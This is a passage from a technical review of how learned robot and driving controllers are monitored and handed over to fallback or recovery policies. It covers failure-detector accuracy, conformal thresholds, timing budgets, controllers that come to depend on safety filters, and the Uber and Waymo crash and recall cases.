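*Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) uses such a model to decide when to switch to a recovery controller, which brings the robot back to its planned path. The controller shrinks the robot's distance from the path at a proportional rate of at least $\gamma$. If disturbances push the robot away at a speed of at most $\bar d$, the distance eventually falls to $\bar d/\gamma$ or less. With $\gamma = 2$ per second and disturbances of up to 0.1 metres per second, the robot ends up within 5 centimetres of its path.

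A monitor usually has to estimate task failures, such as a gripper missing a carrot, from the learned controller's inputs, internal features or outputs, because no sensor measures them directly. The monitor's score then correlates with failure in past data, but that correlation may not hold for a new task.

### How the detectors work

*SAFE* (2025) describes the detector that raised the alarms for two of the fallbacks compared with SafeLoop. In some simulated tests, a VLA's internal features, the numbers it computes before it outputs a command, fell in the same region whenever the robot was failing, even on different tasks. A small network $g$, trained on successful and failed runs, turns the features $e_\tau$ at each step into a value, and one version of the detector adds these values up:

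$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma\big(g(e_\tau)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes each value into the range from 0 to 1. The alarm goes off when $s_t$ exceeds a threshold. All this adds less than a millisecond to each decision.

The researchers tested the detector on a real arm with 13 tasks, using 30 successful and 30 failed attempts at each. They measured how often a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success (ROC-AUC), for which guessing gives 50%. The detector reached 87% on its training tasks but only 64% on new ones, where none of the rival methods did better. The result on new tasks matters more, because people want VLAs largely for their ability to follow new instructions.

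In one simulated test, the detector flagged 40% of the failures after the first time step. The arm had hardly moved by then, so the score probably reflected how difficult the starting scene was. Such a score could help a robot decline a job, but it doesn't indicate when to hand over.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, trained their detector, FAIL-Detect, only on successful runs. In its best version, a network learns to convert observations from those runs into random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. Unfamiliar observations land further from the centre of the distribution than familiar ones, so the detector uses the squared distance from the centre as its score. The detector can reveal kinds of failure that nobody has recorded, but harmless novelty can also raise the score.

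The FAIL-Detect results use balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged. Random guessing gives 50%. FAIL-Detect averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robot arms. These figures use the best of several scoring methods in each setting, whereas a developer would have to choose the method in advance.

*Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model, a network that predicts how the scene will change if the robot carries out its next action chunk. A second network computes a failure score from the series of predictions. The planned action matters because the same image can be normal or show a failure, depending on what the robot was told to do. An object resting on the table is normal before a grasp, but after a command to lift it, it is evidence that the grasp missed.

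Foresight's balanced accuracy was 94% on tasks of about 250 steps, 80% on tasks of about 1,500, and 78% on household tasks of more than 8,000. The best competing method scored 88%, 77% and 64%. Zhang and colleagues chose the alarm setting with the best cross-validated accuracy, and for the household tasks that setting had a nominal false-alarm rate of 20%.

*PATCH* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) detects obstacles instead of failed tasks. It projects the arm's planned motion into the camera image, predicts how that part of the image should change as the arm moves, and raises an alarm only if an unexplained change persists there. On 400 short recordings, it detected 97% of lasting obstructions. It gave false alarms in 5% of undisturbed recordings, 4% of recordings with clutter away from the path, and 7% of recordings in which a hand or towel briefly passed through the path. A detector that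 only measured changes in the image gave false alarms for 97% of the brief obstructions. PATCH needs fixed, calibrated cameras, and these tests don't show whether it would detect a missed grasp.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

SAFE, FAIL-Detect and Foresight all set their thresholds by conformal prediction, a way of turning past scores into a threshold with a known error rate. Foresight's version works as follows:

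1. Engineers collect $n$ successful runs that the detector didn't train on.
2. At each time $t$ they calculate the usual score $\mu_t$ and its usual spread $\sigma_t$.
3. For each run $i$ they record the largest excess over the usual score, $R_i = \max_t\,(s_t^{(i)} - \mu_t)/\sigma_t$.
4. They choose a value $\hat q$ that all but a fraction $\alpha$ of the $R_i$ stay below, and set the threshold at $\delta_t = \mu_t + \hat q\,\sigma_t$.

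Suppose there are 99 such runs and $\alpha$ is 5%. In the textbook version, $\hat q$ is the 95th smallest of the 99 values. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Five of those places are above $\hat q$, so the false-alarm rate is 5%. This holds however the scores are distributed and however bad the detector is.

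This guarantee doesn't limit how many failures the detector misses. A detector that output random numbers would satisfy it and miss about 95% of them. Engineers could calibrate on failed runs instead, but these are scarce, and the next failure may be of a new kind. Even then, the guarantee would not account for severity, so missing a dropped knife would count the same as missing a dropped sponge.

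The 5% false-alarm rate is also an average across tasks, so it could be 1% on one task and 9% on another that is equally common. It is an average over possible calibration sets as well. With 99 calibration runs, about one set in 20 would leave the true false-alarm rate above 9%.

The hardest condition to meet is that new runs resemble the calibration runs, because a robot often needs its fallback when something has changed. On new tasks, SAFE exceeded its nominal false-alarm rate in three of five benchmarks. Xu and colleagues started a towel-folding task with a crumpled towel and an unfamiliar blue spatula beside it. When thresholds were set under ordinary conditions, most of their scoring methods did worse in changed scenes like this one, and some flagged nearly every successful run. Resetting the thresholds using successful runs from the changed scene can help, but someone first has to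 notice the change and collect those runs.

Kim and colleagues distinguish between formal guarantees, statistical support and empirical evidence, and they call uncertainty-triggered intervention immature. On their scale, a conformal threshold gives statistical support for a false-alarm rate, but the share of failures the monitor catches is only an empirical result.

### When failures are rare

Suppose a robot runs 10,000 episodes and fails in 100 of them. Its monitor detects 95% of failures and gives a false alarm in 2% of successful episodes. The monitor then catches 95 failures and misses 5. It also interrupts 198 of the 9,900 successful episodes, so only 95 of its 293 alarms, about a third, are correct.

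In general, if a share $p$ of episodes fail, the monitor detects a share $d$ of the failures, and its false-alarm rate is $f$, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}.$$

The same monitor looks very different as the failure rate changes:

| Episodes that fail | Failures caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 100 | 98% |
| 10% | 950 | 180 | 84% |
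| 1% | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | about 200 | about 5% |

SAFE's real-arm tests and Foresight's household tasks both used equal numbers of successes and failures. That is a sensible way to compare detectors, but a deployed robot would have to fail less often. As developers improve the learned controller, a larger share of the alarms will be false, even if the monitor stays just as good.

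Whether a third is good enough depends on what an alarm triggers. Two needless alarms for each useful one may be acceptable if they only make an arm retreat a short distance, but they could be worse than having no monitor if they make a car stop in its lane. The 5 missed failures also matter, because at 500 episodes a day the robot would have a missed failure about every four days.

### The time budget

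A correct alarm can still come too late. The recovery policy has to take effect before the machine leaves the recoverable set, which requires

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{leave}},$$

where $t_{\text{act}}$ is the time the motors or brakes take to respond and $t_{\text{leave}}$ is the time from the start of the trouble until recovery becomes impossible. Nigam and Talcott (2023), in *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures*, automate two proofs about timing. One concerns whether the monitor checks often enough, and the other whether the system recovers within a bounded time.

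An arm might be moving at 0.5 metres per second when someone pushes a laptop into its path, 0.6 metres ahead. The arm needs 0.1 metres to stop, so it leaves the recoverable set after one second. A monitor that runs only between action chunks may have to wait 0.8 seconds for its next check. Foresight then needs 0.18 seconds to compute its score, and the motors might take another 0.1 seconds to respond. Braking therefore starts after 1.08 seconds, and the arm hits the laptop at about 0.3 metres per second. Zhang and colleagues measured the 0.18 seconds on a data-centre processor, and a robot's own computer would probably be slower.

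PATCH takes 18 milliseconds to process each camera frame. Even if it waited for ten frames in a row at 30 frames a second, the arm would begin to brake after about 0.45 seconds, well within the time available. Zhou and colleagues also tried a general vision-language model as the monitor, but it took 2.85 seconds to answer over the internet, and the arm would have hit the laptop long before that.

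They compared three monitors on real arms, with 20 disturbances each and the same recovery options:

| Monitor | Time per check | Correct alarms | Correct resumptions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector modelled on an earlier method, FIPER | 4 ms | 16 | 7 | 6 |
| Vision-language model | 2,850 ms | 17 | 4 | 3 |
| PATCH | 18 ms | 18 | 18 | 17 |

The three monitors gave nearly the same number of correct alarms. The vision-language model's answer could arrive after contact. The FIPER-style detector was the fastest but often failed to detect that the obstruction had gone. If the task has to continue, the monitor must therefore also determine when to hand control back to the learned controller.

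Some failures happen too fast for a handover. A glass that slips from a gripper 0.8 metres above the floor lands in 0.4 seconds. A monitor that waits for the next action chunk can't save it, and even a fast one would have to detect the loosening grip before the glass fell.

### After the last chance

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured how late real alarms are. They saved the complete state of a simulator and a VLA at regular points in each run, then replayed the run many times from each point, either letting the VLA continue or first running a fixed script. The script stops the arm, lowers and releases anything the arm seems to be holding, retracts the arm, and returns control to the VLA. The last point from which a replay would probably succeed is the last chance to rescue the attempt.

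One study examined 66 failures of OpenVLA-OFT on altered versions of the LIBERO tasks, looking for points from which the task could still be completed. Such a point existed in 14 of the failures if OpenVLA-OFT simply continued, and in 33 if a scripted fallback took over. With the script, the last such point typically came at step 64 of 220. A monitor that raised the alarm when the arm had made no progress for a while detected 88% of the failures, but on average only at step 133.

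Waiting for a visible accident would not have been much better. In the runs that continuing could have rescued and in which the arm later dropped something, the last chance to rescue the run typically came 34 steps before the drop. The missed chances were only partly due to the monitors, because the last chance came so early that an alarm at a random moment would also have missed it in about 73% of the failures that could be rescued. In 32 of the 66 failures, neither option worked from any saved point, so a faster monitor would not have helped without a better recovery policy.

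"Rescue" here means finishing the task before time runs out. An arm that stops at step 133 can no longer finish in time, but stopping may still keep it from breaking something at step 150. The simulations didn't measure damage, so they can't show how many alarms would have come in time to prevent it.

### Interrupting a controller that would have recovered

Learned controllers sometimes correct their own mistakes, and a monitor may not detect this. Zhang and colleagues trained their failure detector, Foresight, on runs of one controller and tested it on another. When trained on $\pi_{0.5}$, a large VLA, and tested on a smaller controller called ACT, it worked well, with an ROC-AUC of 94%. When trained on ACT and tested on $\pi_{0.5}$, it scored 56%, barely better than guessing. They suggest that ACT may fail after missing a toy lion, whereas $\pi_{0.5}$ may pick up a banana and then come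 back for the lion. A detector trained without examples of such recoveries may classify them as failures.

Interrupting a controller can also remove its chance of success. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues deliberately weakened OpenVLA-OFT by adding random errors to its movements. Of 51 failed runs, 50 had a point from which the controller would probably have succeeded by continuing, but only 43 had a point from which it would probably have succeeded after the script ran. In a set with larger errors, the numbers were 51 and 41 out of 87.

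They also calculated when it pays to stop a run and start again. They set the cost of a reset at 1 and the time of a typical successful run at 0.1. A failed run used up all 220 steps, which cost about 0.23, so a perfect detector could save at most that much per failure. A false alarm cost about 1.24, mainly for a needless reset and a new attempt. With 13.7% of runs failing, there were 0.159 failures for every success, and the highest false-alarm rate that a perfect detector could afford was about

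$$0.159 \times \frac{0.23}{1.24} \approx 2.9\%.$$

The progress monitor raised its alarms so late that it could save time only if its false-alarm rate was no higher than 1.0%. Its target rate was 5%, and its actual rate was 7.25%. A detector modelled on SAFE, with the same target, averaged 26.5% on tasks it had not trained on. In the two main tests, none of the monitors was shown to save time compared with never intervening. The SAFE-style detector did save time in some tests where the controller was much weaker, including one where 34% of runs failed. Running the script instead of a full reset reduced the extra time by a factor of between 3 and 13.

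This calculation counts only time and resets. If each failure also did damage equivalent to two resets, and an alarm prevented that damage, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate would be about 23% for a perfect detector and about 19% for the progress monitor. A rate of 7.25% would then be well worth accepting, provided the alarms came before the damage. A monitor that is useless for a robot sorting sponges can therefore be valuable for one handling glasses.

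Even when an alarm is correct, a repair may turn out no better than carrying on, so Wen and colleagues compare predicted outcomes instead of using an alarm threshold.

A monitor could also leave the learned controller in charge until shortly before the recovery deadline, the last moment at which a handover would still work. This requires an estimate of how soon the deadline will come, and conformal prediction can provide a statistical lower bound from measured deadlines. For example, engineers could measure the time from the first sign of trouble to the deadline in 99 failed runs. If the fifth-shortest time is 1.2 seconds, a new failure of the same kind has at most a 5% chance of a shorter time. A monitor whose handover takes 0.4 seconds could then give the controller 0.8 seconds to correct itself.

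Such a certificate would apply only to the recovery policy the engineers used, since a better one moves the deadline. Measuring the deadlines also means replaying each failure from many points, which is hardly possible outside a simulator. The chance of recovery also doesn't always fall steadily. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues looked at 20 failures more closely, and in 8 of them the script's chance of success rose and fell during the run, so a robot might be recoverable at step 60 but not at step 40. The certificate should therefore use the first moment when recovery stops working, which leaves the controller less time.

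### Two cases on the road

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and failed to predict her path correctly. It identified the collision risk only 1.2 seconds before impact.

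Even then, the car didn't brake. Uber had programmed the software to delay hard braking for one second while it checked the hazard, because the company was worried about false alarms. Volvo's own emergency braking was switched off while Uber's system drove. The safety driver, who was supposed to step in, had been looking at her phone.

The car was travelling at about 19 metres per second and was roughly 23 metres from the pedestrian when the software identified the danger. Uber's delay, which reduced needless braking, then used up nearly all the time left to brake. If the car had braked at 7 metres per second squared after a delay of only 0.3 seconds, it would still have hit her, but at about 11 metres per second instead of 17, with less than half the energy. The four seconds of inconsistent classification mattered more, because braking at the start of them would have stopped the car well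 short of her.

Waymo's flooded-road recall shows that detecting a hazard isn't enough either. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because their software might slow down but not stop for such water on higher-speed roads.

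A car that enters deep water slowly can still lose control, so slowing down is not a reliable fallback when the software can't tell a deep flood from a large puddle. Stopping for every puddle on a fast road would risk collisions from behind.

Waymo's interim remedy restricted where and when its cars could drive, using weather-related controls and map changes. Waymo was still working on a final remedy when it filed the report in May. The restrictions keep cars away from floods so they don't have to estimate the water's depth. They work only where someone has foreseen the risk of flooding, and they also keep cars off roads that turn out to be dry.

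### What would settle it

Physical monitors already support safety claims about the hazards they measure. To make such a claim for a learned detector, a developer would first have to show how many harmful failures it misses on tasks not used in its training or calibration. If it catches all of 299 such failures, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of failures like them. If 1% of episodes end in a harmful failure, collecting 299 failures takes about 30,000 episodes, or 500 hours at one minute each. Causing failures on purpose would be quicker, but those failures may not resemble the ones that happen in use.

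The developer would also have to compare the time of each alarm with the recovery deadline, because accuracy over a whole run can be misleading. In the simulations by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, every failed run lasted until the time limit, so elapsed time alone separated failures from successes perfectly. When they counted only the early part of each run, the progress monitor's ROC-AUC fell from 98% to 64%. SAFE avoided this problem in its LIBERO tests by cutting all runs of a task to the same length.

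A monitor should do better than simple alternatives, including leaving the robot alone. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested 15 combinations of monitor and test set. The monitors did better in 61 of 75 comparisons on the usual measures of accuracy and timing, but no monitor reliably did less harm than never intervening in any of the 15 combinations. In one main test, a rule that stopped every run at step 168, without using any sensor, did less harm than the progress monitor.

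No published learned detector has passed all of these tests. Until one does, a developer can use a learned detector to save time and perhaps prevent some damage, but shouldn't count on it to catch a dangerous failure. If a physical sensor can measure the hazard, the developer can base the safety claim on that sensor. If none can, as with a robot that might pour water over a laptop, the developer has to keep the laptop out of reach or give the robot a different job.

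## Does a tested fallback still work when a learned controller calls it?

Even when a monitor hands over control in time, the recovery policy still has to work. Engineers usually test that policy alone, from starting states they choose. In use, the learned controller's mistakes determine where the recovery policy starts. If those states differ from the tested ones, the measured success rate may be weak evidence of how well the learned controller and recovery policy work together.

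### The states at handover

Imagine an arm with a script that retracts the hand. In easy states, with the gripper empty or holding a loose object, the script succeeds 99.9% of the time. In hard states, with an object wedged in a drawer or held over the edge of a table, it succeeds 90% of the time. If a share $h$ of the starting states is hard, the failure rate is

$$F(h) = 0.001\,(1-h) + 0.1\,h.$$

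In the engineers' tests, 5% of the states are hard, and the measured failure rate is about 0.6%. But this learned controller has trouble mainly when objects jam, and 60% of its handovers start in hard states. The failure rate in use is therefore about 6%, ten times the tested rate, even though the arm and the script are the same.

Engineers who record results from easy and hard states separately can recalculate the failure rate for any mix of the two. But in 1,000 tests, only 50 would start from hard states, and five failures among those 50 are compatible with a true failure rate from about 3% to 22%. Recalculating also can't account for kinds of states the tests left out.

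Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboRecover*, measured a similar gap for learned controllers in simulation. They replayed the commands of a run up to the point where it had gone wrong, then let a controller continue from there. UnifoLM completed 98.8% of tasks from the usual start but only 48.0% from these states. $\pi_{0.5}$ did slightly worse from the usual start (94.2%) but much better after a mistake (64.4%), so a ranking based on usual starts would favor the controller that recovered less often. The size of the drop partly reflects how the researchers chose the states, since they excluded those that reference controllers found very easy or nearly impossible.

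### When a fallback is worse than none

*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) tested recovery policies in the states where a controller hands over to them. Simulated legged robots were trained to move, and a separate recovery policy took over whenever a robot strayed too far from upright. The recovery policies were neural networks, trained beforehand and then frozen. Starting from states that a trained controller had driven the robot into, they succeeded 97–100% of the time on two robots but only 70–91% on a third.

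Researchers screened recovery policies for a two-legged walker before using them. They let a walker move without help and saved 200 states in which it crossed the handover threshold. Without intervention, 88–97% of such states led to a fall within about 20 steps. They counted how often each recovery policy saved the walker from these states, then trained new walkers with each policy for 8 million steps.

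| Recovery policy | Falls during training | Average steps per fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37,954 | 211 |
| Saves 97% | 9,634 | 830 |
| Saves 72% | 120,080 | 67 |
| Saves 58% | 115,608 | 69 |

A recovery policy that saved the walker almost three quarters of the time led to three times as many falls as using no recovery policy. It took over at every excursion and often failed, and the walker hardly learned to walk. The screening predicted this outcome, but a recovery policy's score from its own training didn't.

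Even the best recovery policy depended on the monitor to hand over control. With an earlier measure of distance from upright, a walker could sink to the ground without reaching the handover threshold. The policy still passed its screening, saving 96–99% of the walkers, but training with it led to about 33,000 to 35,500 falls, not many fewer than with no fallback. Daneshmand and colleagues leave scripted resets and emergency stops in driving to future work, so 97% isn't a passing threshold for those fallbacks. The falls also happened during training, when the controller was still changing.

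### One safety filter, five controllers

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines the same safety filter with several controllers. In its simulated game, a four-legged robot tries to reach a line that another defends. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The filter replaces a dangerous command with a nearby one that it rates as safe, or calls a learned fallback if it finds none.

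Four of the controllers had trained without the filter, using different ways of discouraging violations. The fifth had trained with it.

| How the controller trained | Safe rounds, filter off | Safe rounds, filter on | Wins, filter off | Wins, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A violation ends the attempt | 69.7% | 69.1% | 68.1% | 46.0% |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 68.9% | 76.6% | 51.4% | 41.6% |
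| Violation limit, constrained updates | 46.9% | 71.4% | 22.3% | 30.6% |
| Violation limit, adjustable penalty | 67.6% | 75.7% | 63.0% | 49.5% |
| With the filter in place | – | 87.9% | – | 77.5% |

With the filter on, 69% to 88% of rounds were safe, depending on the controller. For the first controller, the filter did not change average safety and lowered the win rate by 22 percentage points. Wu and colleagues explain that controllers trained without the filter keep proposing unsafe actions in some states, so the filter must intervene often.

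The results varied considerably between training runs, and the filter worked better in a second version of the game, where it made all four of the other controllers safer. One of them had slightly more safe rounds than the controller trained with the filter. A developer therefore can't assume either that a filter will fail with a new controller or that it will work as well as before.

### What retraining changes

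Retraining the learned controller changes the states in which handovers happen, even if the fallback stays the same. Suppose the arm from the first example hands over 100 times in 10,000 tasks, 40 times from easy states and 60 times from hard ones. After engineers retrain the controller, it hands over only 4 times from easy states and 30 times from hard ones.

The expected number of failed retractions falls from about 6 to 3, but the failure rate per handover rises from 6% to almost 9%, because most of the handovers that disappeared were easy. A developer who tracked only the fallback's success rate would think the machine had become more dangerous, while one who tracked only the number of handovers would overestimate the improvement. Retraining can also actually make the machine more dangerous, for example if objects are wedged more firmly by a faster controller than they were in any test.

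Controllers can differ greatly in the states they handle well. Li and colleagues compared six controllers on each of two simulated platforms. The best single controller recovered in 64.4% of attempts on one platform and 59.5% on the other. Choosing the best controller for each state in hindsight would have raised these rates to 91.8% and 95.6%. Those higher figures are optimistic because they rely on hindsight, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a new controller has its own difficult states.

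Engineers can use saved failures to check a new version of a learned controller. *FailPoint-X* (2026) restores a simulator to the middle of a recorded failure, clears any queued commands and lets the controller continue. It also measures whether retraining has made the controller worse at ordinary tasks. The restarts test whether the new version copes with known failures, but it may hand over to the fallback from states that nobody has saved.

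### Relying on the safety layer

A controller trained with a fallback may learn to rely on it. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, 2022) trained 880 controllers to find out how often this happens. "Run-time assurance" is their term for a safety layer that monitors a controller and overrides unsafe commands.

The controllers learned either to balance a pendulum or to dock a small spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The spacecraft started 100 to 150 metres from its target and had to arrive at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The safety layer enforced a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft approached, from about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres. The researchers varied the learning algorithm, the safety layer and how training handled interventions, with ten random seeds for each combination. They then tested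 each trained controller 100 times with the layer on and 100 times with it off.

The next table covers one learning algorithm, PPO, with a layer that simulates its backup controller before deciding whether to intervene.

| Task | Penalty for interventions in training | Success, layer on | Success, layer off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in 2D | No | 92% | 34% |
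| Docking in 2D | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in 3D | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in 3D | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that learned controllers "sometimes" become dependent on the fallback. Whether this happened varied with the random seed, and a penalty for interventions made it less likely but did not rule it out.

A controller can depend on a safety layer even if its success rate barely drops without it. Another test used a different layer, based on a precomputed safe set, with 2D docking controllers. Those trained without the penalty succeeded 85% of the time with the layer on and 83% with it off, but with it off they broke a safety limit on about 155 of 230 steps. Controllers trained with the penalty did so on about one step in 565.

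Dependence was especially strong when the training data recorded the fallback's action as if the controller had chosen it. Pendulum controllers trained this way with PPO lasted all 200 steps with the layer on, but only 65 on average with it off. *Neural Simplex Architecture*, by Phan, Grosu and colleagues, reports the same problem in its own pendulum tests. Controllers trained on corrected actions proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 tests, while controllers penalised for such commands never did. A likely reason is that the corrected data leave out the controller's own mistakes, so it cannot learn from them.

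Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, reply that dependence isn't a problem if the filter stays in place. A controller trained without the filter may clash with it later. In one of their experiments, a small drone trained that way followed its path poorly once they added the filter, while one trained with the filter flew more smoothly. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training under a filter needn't reduce the performance a controller can eventually reach.

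This reply is sound for a permanent filter, but it changes what a developer can claim in the safety case. Suppose the developer expects the controller to need its fallback in 1% of tasks, and the fallback fails 1% of the time. Together they fail once in 10,000 tasks. If the controller has learned to use the fallback in 30% of tasks, they fail 30 times as often. Someone who counts the controller and the fallback as two independent protections would miss this increase.

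The simplest check is to switch the fallback off in simulation. When Daneshmand and colleagues did this with their best two-legged walker, its average reward fell from 636 to 260. In late training, the recovery policy had been in control for 27% of the steps. Two of their other robots had become able to manage without it. To discourage dependence, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward,

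$$\alpha\,\lVert u_{\text{proposed}} - u_{\text{safe}} \rVert^2,$$

which grows with the size of the filter's correction. The weight $\alpha$ sets how strongly training discourages corrections, and no setting guarantees that the finished controller will need none.

### Giving control back

In classical Simplex, once the learned controller proposes a single unrecoverable command, the recovery policy takes over and stays in control until a person re-enables the learned controller. This caution is justified because nothing has corrected the fault that caused the handover, but waiting for a person is impractical for a robot that drops something every few minutes.

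Neural Simplex adds a rule for returning control and a way to retrain the controller in the meantime. One version of the rule simulates the learned controller for a number of steps and returns control only if no new handover would occur. A simpler version waits until the machine is well away from the handover boundary. In tests with a simulated rover, the rover had to be at least

$$m\,v_{\max}\,\Delta t + d_{\text{safe}} + d_{\text{brake}} + \varepsilon$$

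from the nearest obstacle. Here $m$ is 5 time steps of $\Delta t = 0.1$ seconds, $v_{\max}$ is 0.8 metres per second, $d_{\text{safe}}$ is a safety margin of 0.2 metres, and $d_{\text{brake}}$ is the 0.2 metres that the rover needs to stop from full speed. The last term, $\varepsilon$, allows 1 centimetre for obstacles that stick out between two sensor beams. The total is 0.81 metres. At full speed, the handover to the fallback happens at about 0.41 metres, so the rover has to gain some distance before the learned controller resumes. This prevents rapid switching back and forth.

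While the fallback drives, the learned controller runs in "shadow mode". It keeps proposing commands, and the software simulates each one for a single step instead of carrying it out. Unrecoverable proposals receive a large penalty, and the controller retrains on the results. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which gave about 71,000 training updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the controller without the fallback from 1,000 starting points. Runs with an unrecoverable command had fallen from 100 to 8, and runs that reached the target had risen from 865 to 970. Ordinary training on three million more samples improved the controller less.

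The monitor still checks every command after control returns to the learned controller, so safety doesn't depend on the rule for returning control. Retraining the controller doesn't weaken a safety guarantee based on a proof about the fallback. But if the guarantee is based on tests that start from the old controller's handover states, those tests become out of date when the controller changes during operation.

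### Resuming from an unfamiliar state

A safe place to resume may still be unfamiliar to the learned controller. Telrandhe and Sharma's arm failed in ordinary use until a script returned it to the position where every demonstration had begun. After an intervention, the arm may be in a familiar pose while the objects are in unfamiliar positions. For a related reason, *RaC* (2025), a method for training robots on human corrections, ends each training episode after a correction. The rest of the episode would start from a state that the person and the controller had produced together, which may differ from the states the controller reaches alone.

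A controller that has failed often fails again if it gets control back in the same state. On one of Li and colleagues' platforms, the controller that had caused a failure recovered from it in only 15–20% of attempts, while the best alternative recovered in 58–70%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the first controller, because the test states came from runs it had failed. But the same is true when a real system returns control to a controller after it fails.

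A learned controller can succeed more often if the robot returns to a slightly earlier state before trying again. In simulation, Li and colleagues raised $\pi_{0.5}$'s success rate from 64.4% to 74.0% by restarting it from 30 steps earlier, and to 77.0% when a learned monitor chose when to go back. The simulator also returned the objects to their earlier positions. A real arm can retrace its path, but that doesn't put a fallen cup back on the table, so these figures are probably optimistic for real robots.

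The software also has to discard old plans, because an action chunk computed before the intervention may send the arm straight back into the situation that triggered it. *Rewind-IL* (2026) returns the arm to a recent checkpoint that matches the demonstrations, clears the controller's stale memory and restarts it.

Another approach is to keep the machine close to familiar states throughout. Römer and colleagues' PACS does this by stopping the arm along its planned path. *PC-Diffuser* (2026) applies the idea to driving by keeping the planned steering and changing only the acceleration. The car stays on its planned path, but the filter can't steer around an obstacle when there is too little room to brake.

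### Repeated resets and retries

If the learned controller makes the same mistake after every reset, the machine can repeat the cycle indefinitely. For example, an arm may retract, return to a jammed ring, fail and retract again. A faster form is "chattering", in which the controller keeps issuing commands that a safety filter corrects, so the machine jerks or oscillates.

Engineers limit such cycles with a cooldown, which sets a minimum time between recoveries, and a retry budget, which caps their number. As with Telrandhe and Sharma's arm, the right budget depends on why attempts fail. Suppose half of all failures have a passing cause, so that each retry works 60% of the time, and the other half have a lasting cause, so that no retry works. After three failed retries, the chance that the cause is lasting is

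$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.4^3} \approx 94\%.$$

A fourth retry would then succeed less than 4% of the time. Each cycle also uses the fallback again, so a fallback that looks adequate for one handover can be inadequate for repeated handovers. If the object is wedged and the retraction fails 10% of the time, three cycles give a 27% chance of at least one failed retraction.

SafeLoop limits rollbacks and has a cooldown, but Lou and colleagues note that deterministic failures may still repeat. A cooldown should apply only to task recoveries, because an arm that has just retried must still stop for a person. On the road, existing rules require checks and human decisions before a restart, which makes rapid loops less likely.

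### What a proof can settle

Defenders of verified fallbacks have a good answer to the sampling problem. If a recovery policy provably works from every state in its recoverable set, and the monitor always hands over inside that set, it doesn't matter which of those states the learned controller tends to reach. Neither retraining the controller nor its dependence on the fallback can invalidate the proof. A proof, unlike a sample of tests, therefore allows the "separation" that Wan and colleagues describe, in which developers replace the controller without repeating the safety argument.

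The retracting arm's script fails one time in ten in the hard states, so those states would have to lie outside the recoverable set. The monitor would then have to act before the object became wedged, which may be harder than improving the script.

Safety proofs exist mainly where engineers can model how the machine moves and define the harm by distance, speed or energy. Examples include braking for an obstacle, following a fail-safe trajectory in traffic that obeys the law, and stopping an arm along its path before a person can reach it. In a comparison by Miller and colleagues, all the established methods that can guarantee safety need a mathematical model of the machine. Their own method learns when to switch and doesn't need such a model.

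No comparable proof covers a script that pulls a wedged object out of a drawer, because the outcome depends on friction and contact forces that the software can't measure well. A reset that has to recognise objects, or a car that has to find a clear shoulder, also depends on learned perception. Existing theory covers ideal learned safety filters, but Wu and colleagues say guarantees for imperfect filters remain an open problem. Violations still occurred in about 12% of simulated rounds with their filter, even when the controller had been trained to work with it.

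The controller can also lead the machine into places where a proof's assumptions fail. The rover's proof holds only if obstacles stick out by no more than 1 centimetre between sensor beams. A controller that often drives close to thin poles will put that assumption at risk far more often than one that stays in the open.

A proof that a car can always brake in time doesn't show where it will stop. If the learned controller tends to get confused at busy junctions, the car will tend to stop there. The developer would still have to find out where the controller hands over to the fallback and whether those are acceptable places to leave a car.

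## What evidence would validate the pair

Validating a learned controller and its fallback requires evidence about the monitor, the recovery policy, the end state and how they all work together. Operators of large fleets suggest measuring how often the vehicles hurt someone instead of assessing each part, because that is what other road users care about and a fleet that drives far enough can measure it directly.

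### Judging the machine by its record

Evaluators can use a crash record without modelling the brakes or listing every hazard. It includes crashes caused by late handovers, failed recoveries, bad stopping places and combinations of failures that no engineer thought of. Evaluators can also compare it with the record of human drivers. If a fleet does far less harm than they do, keeping it off the road until engineers can explain every component will lead to more deaths. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

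By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
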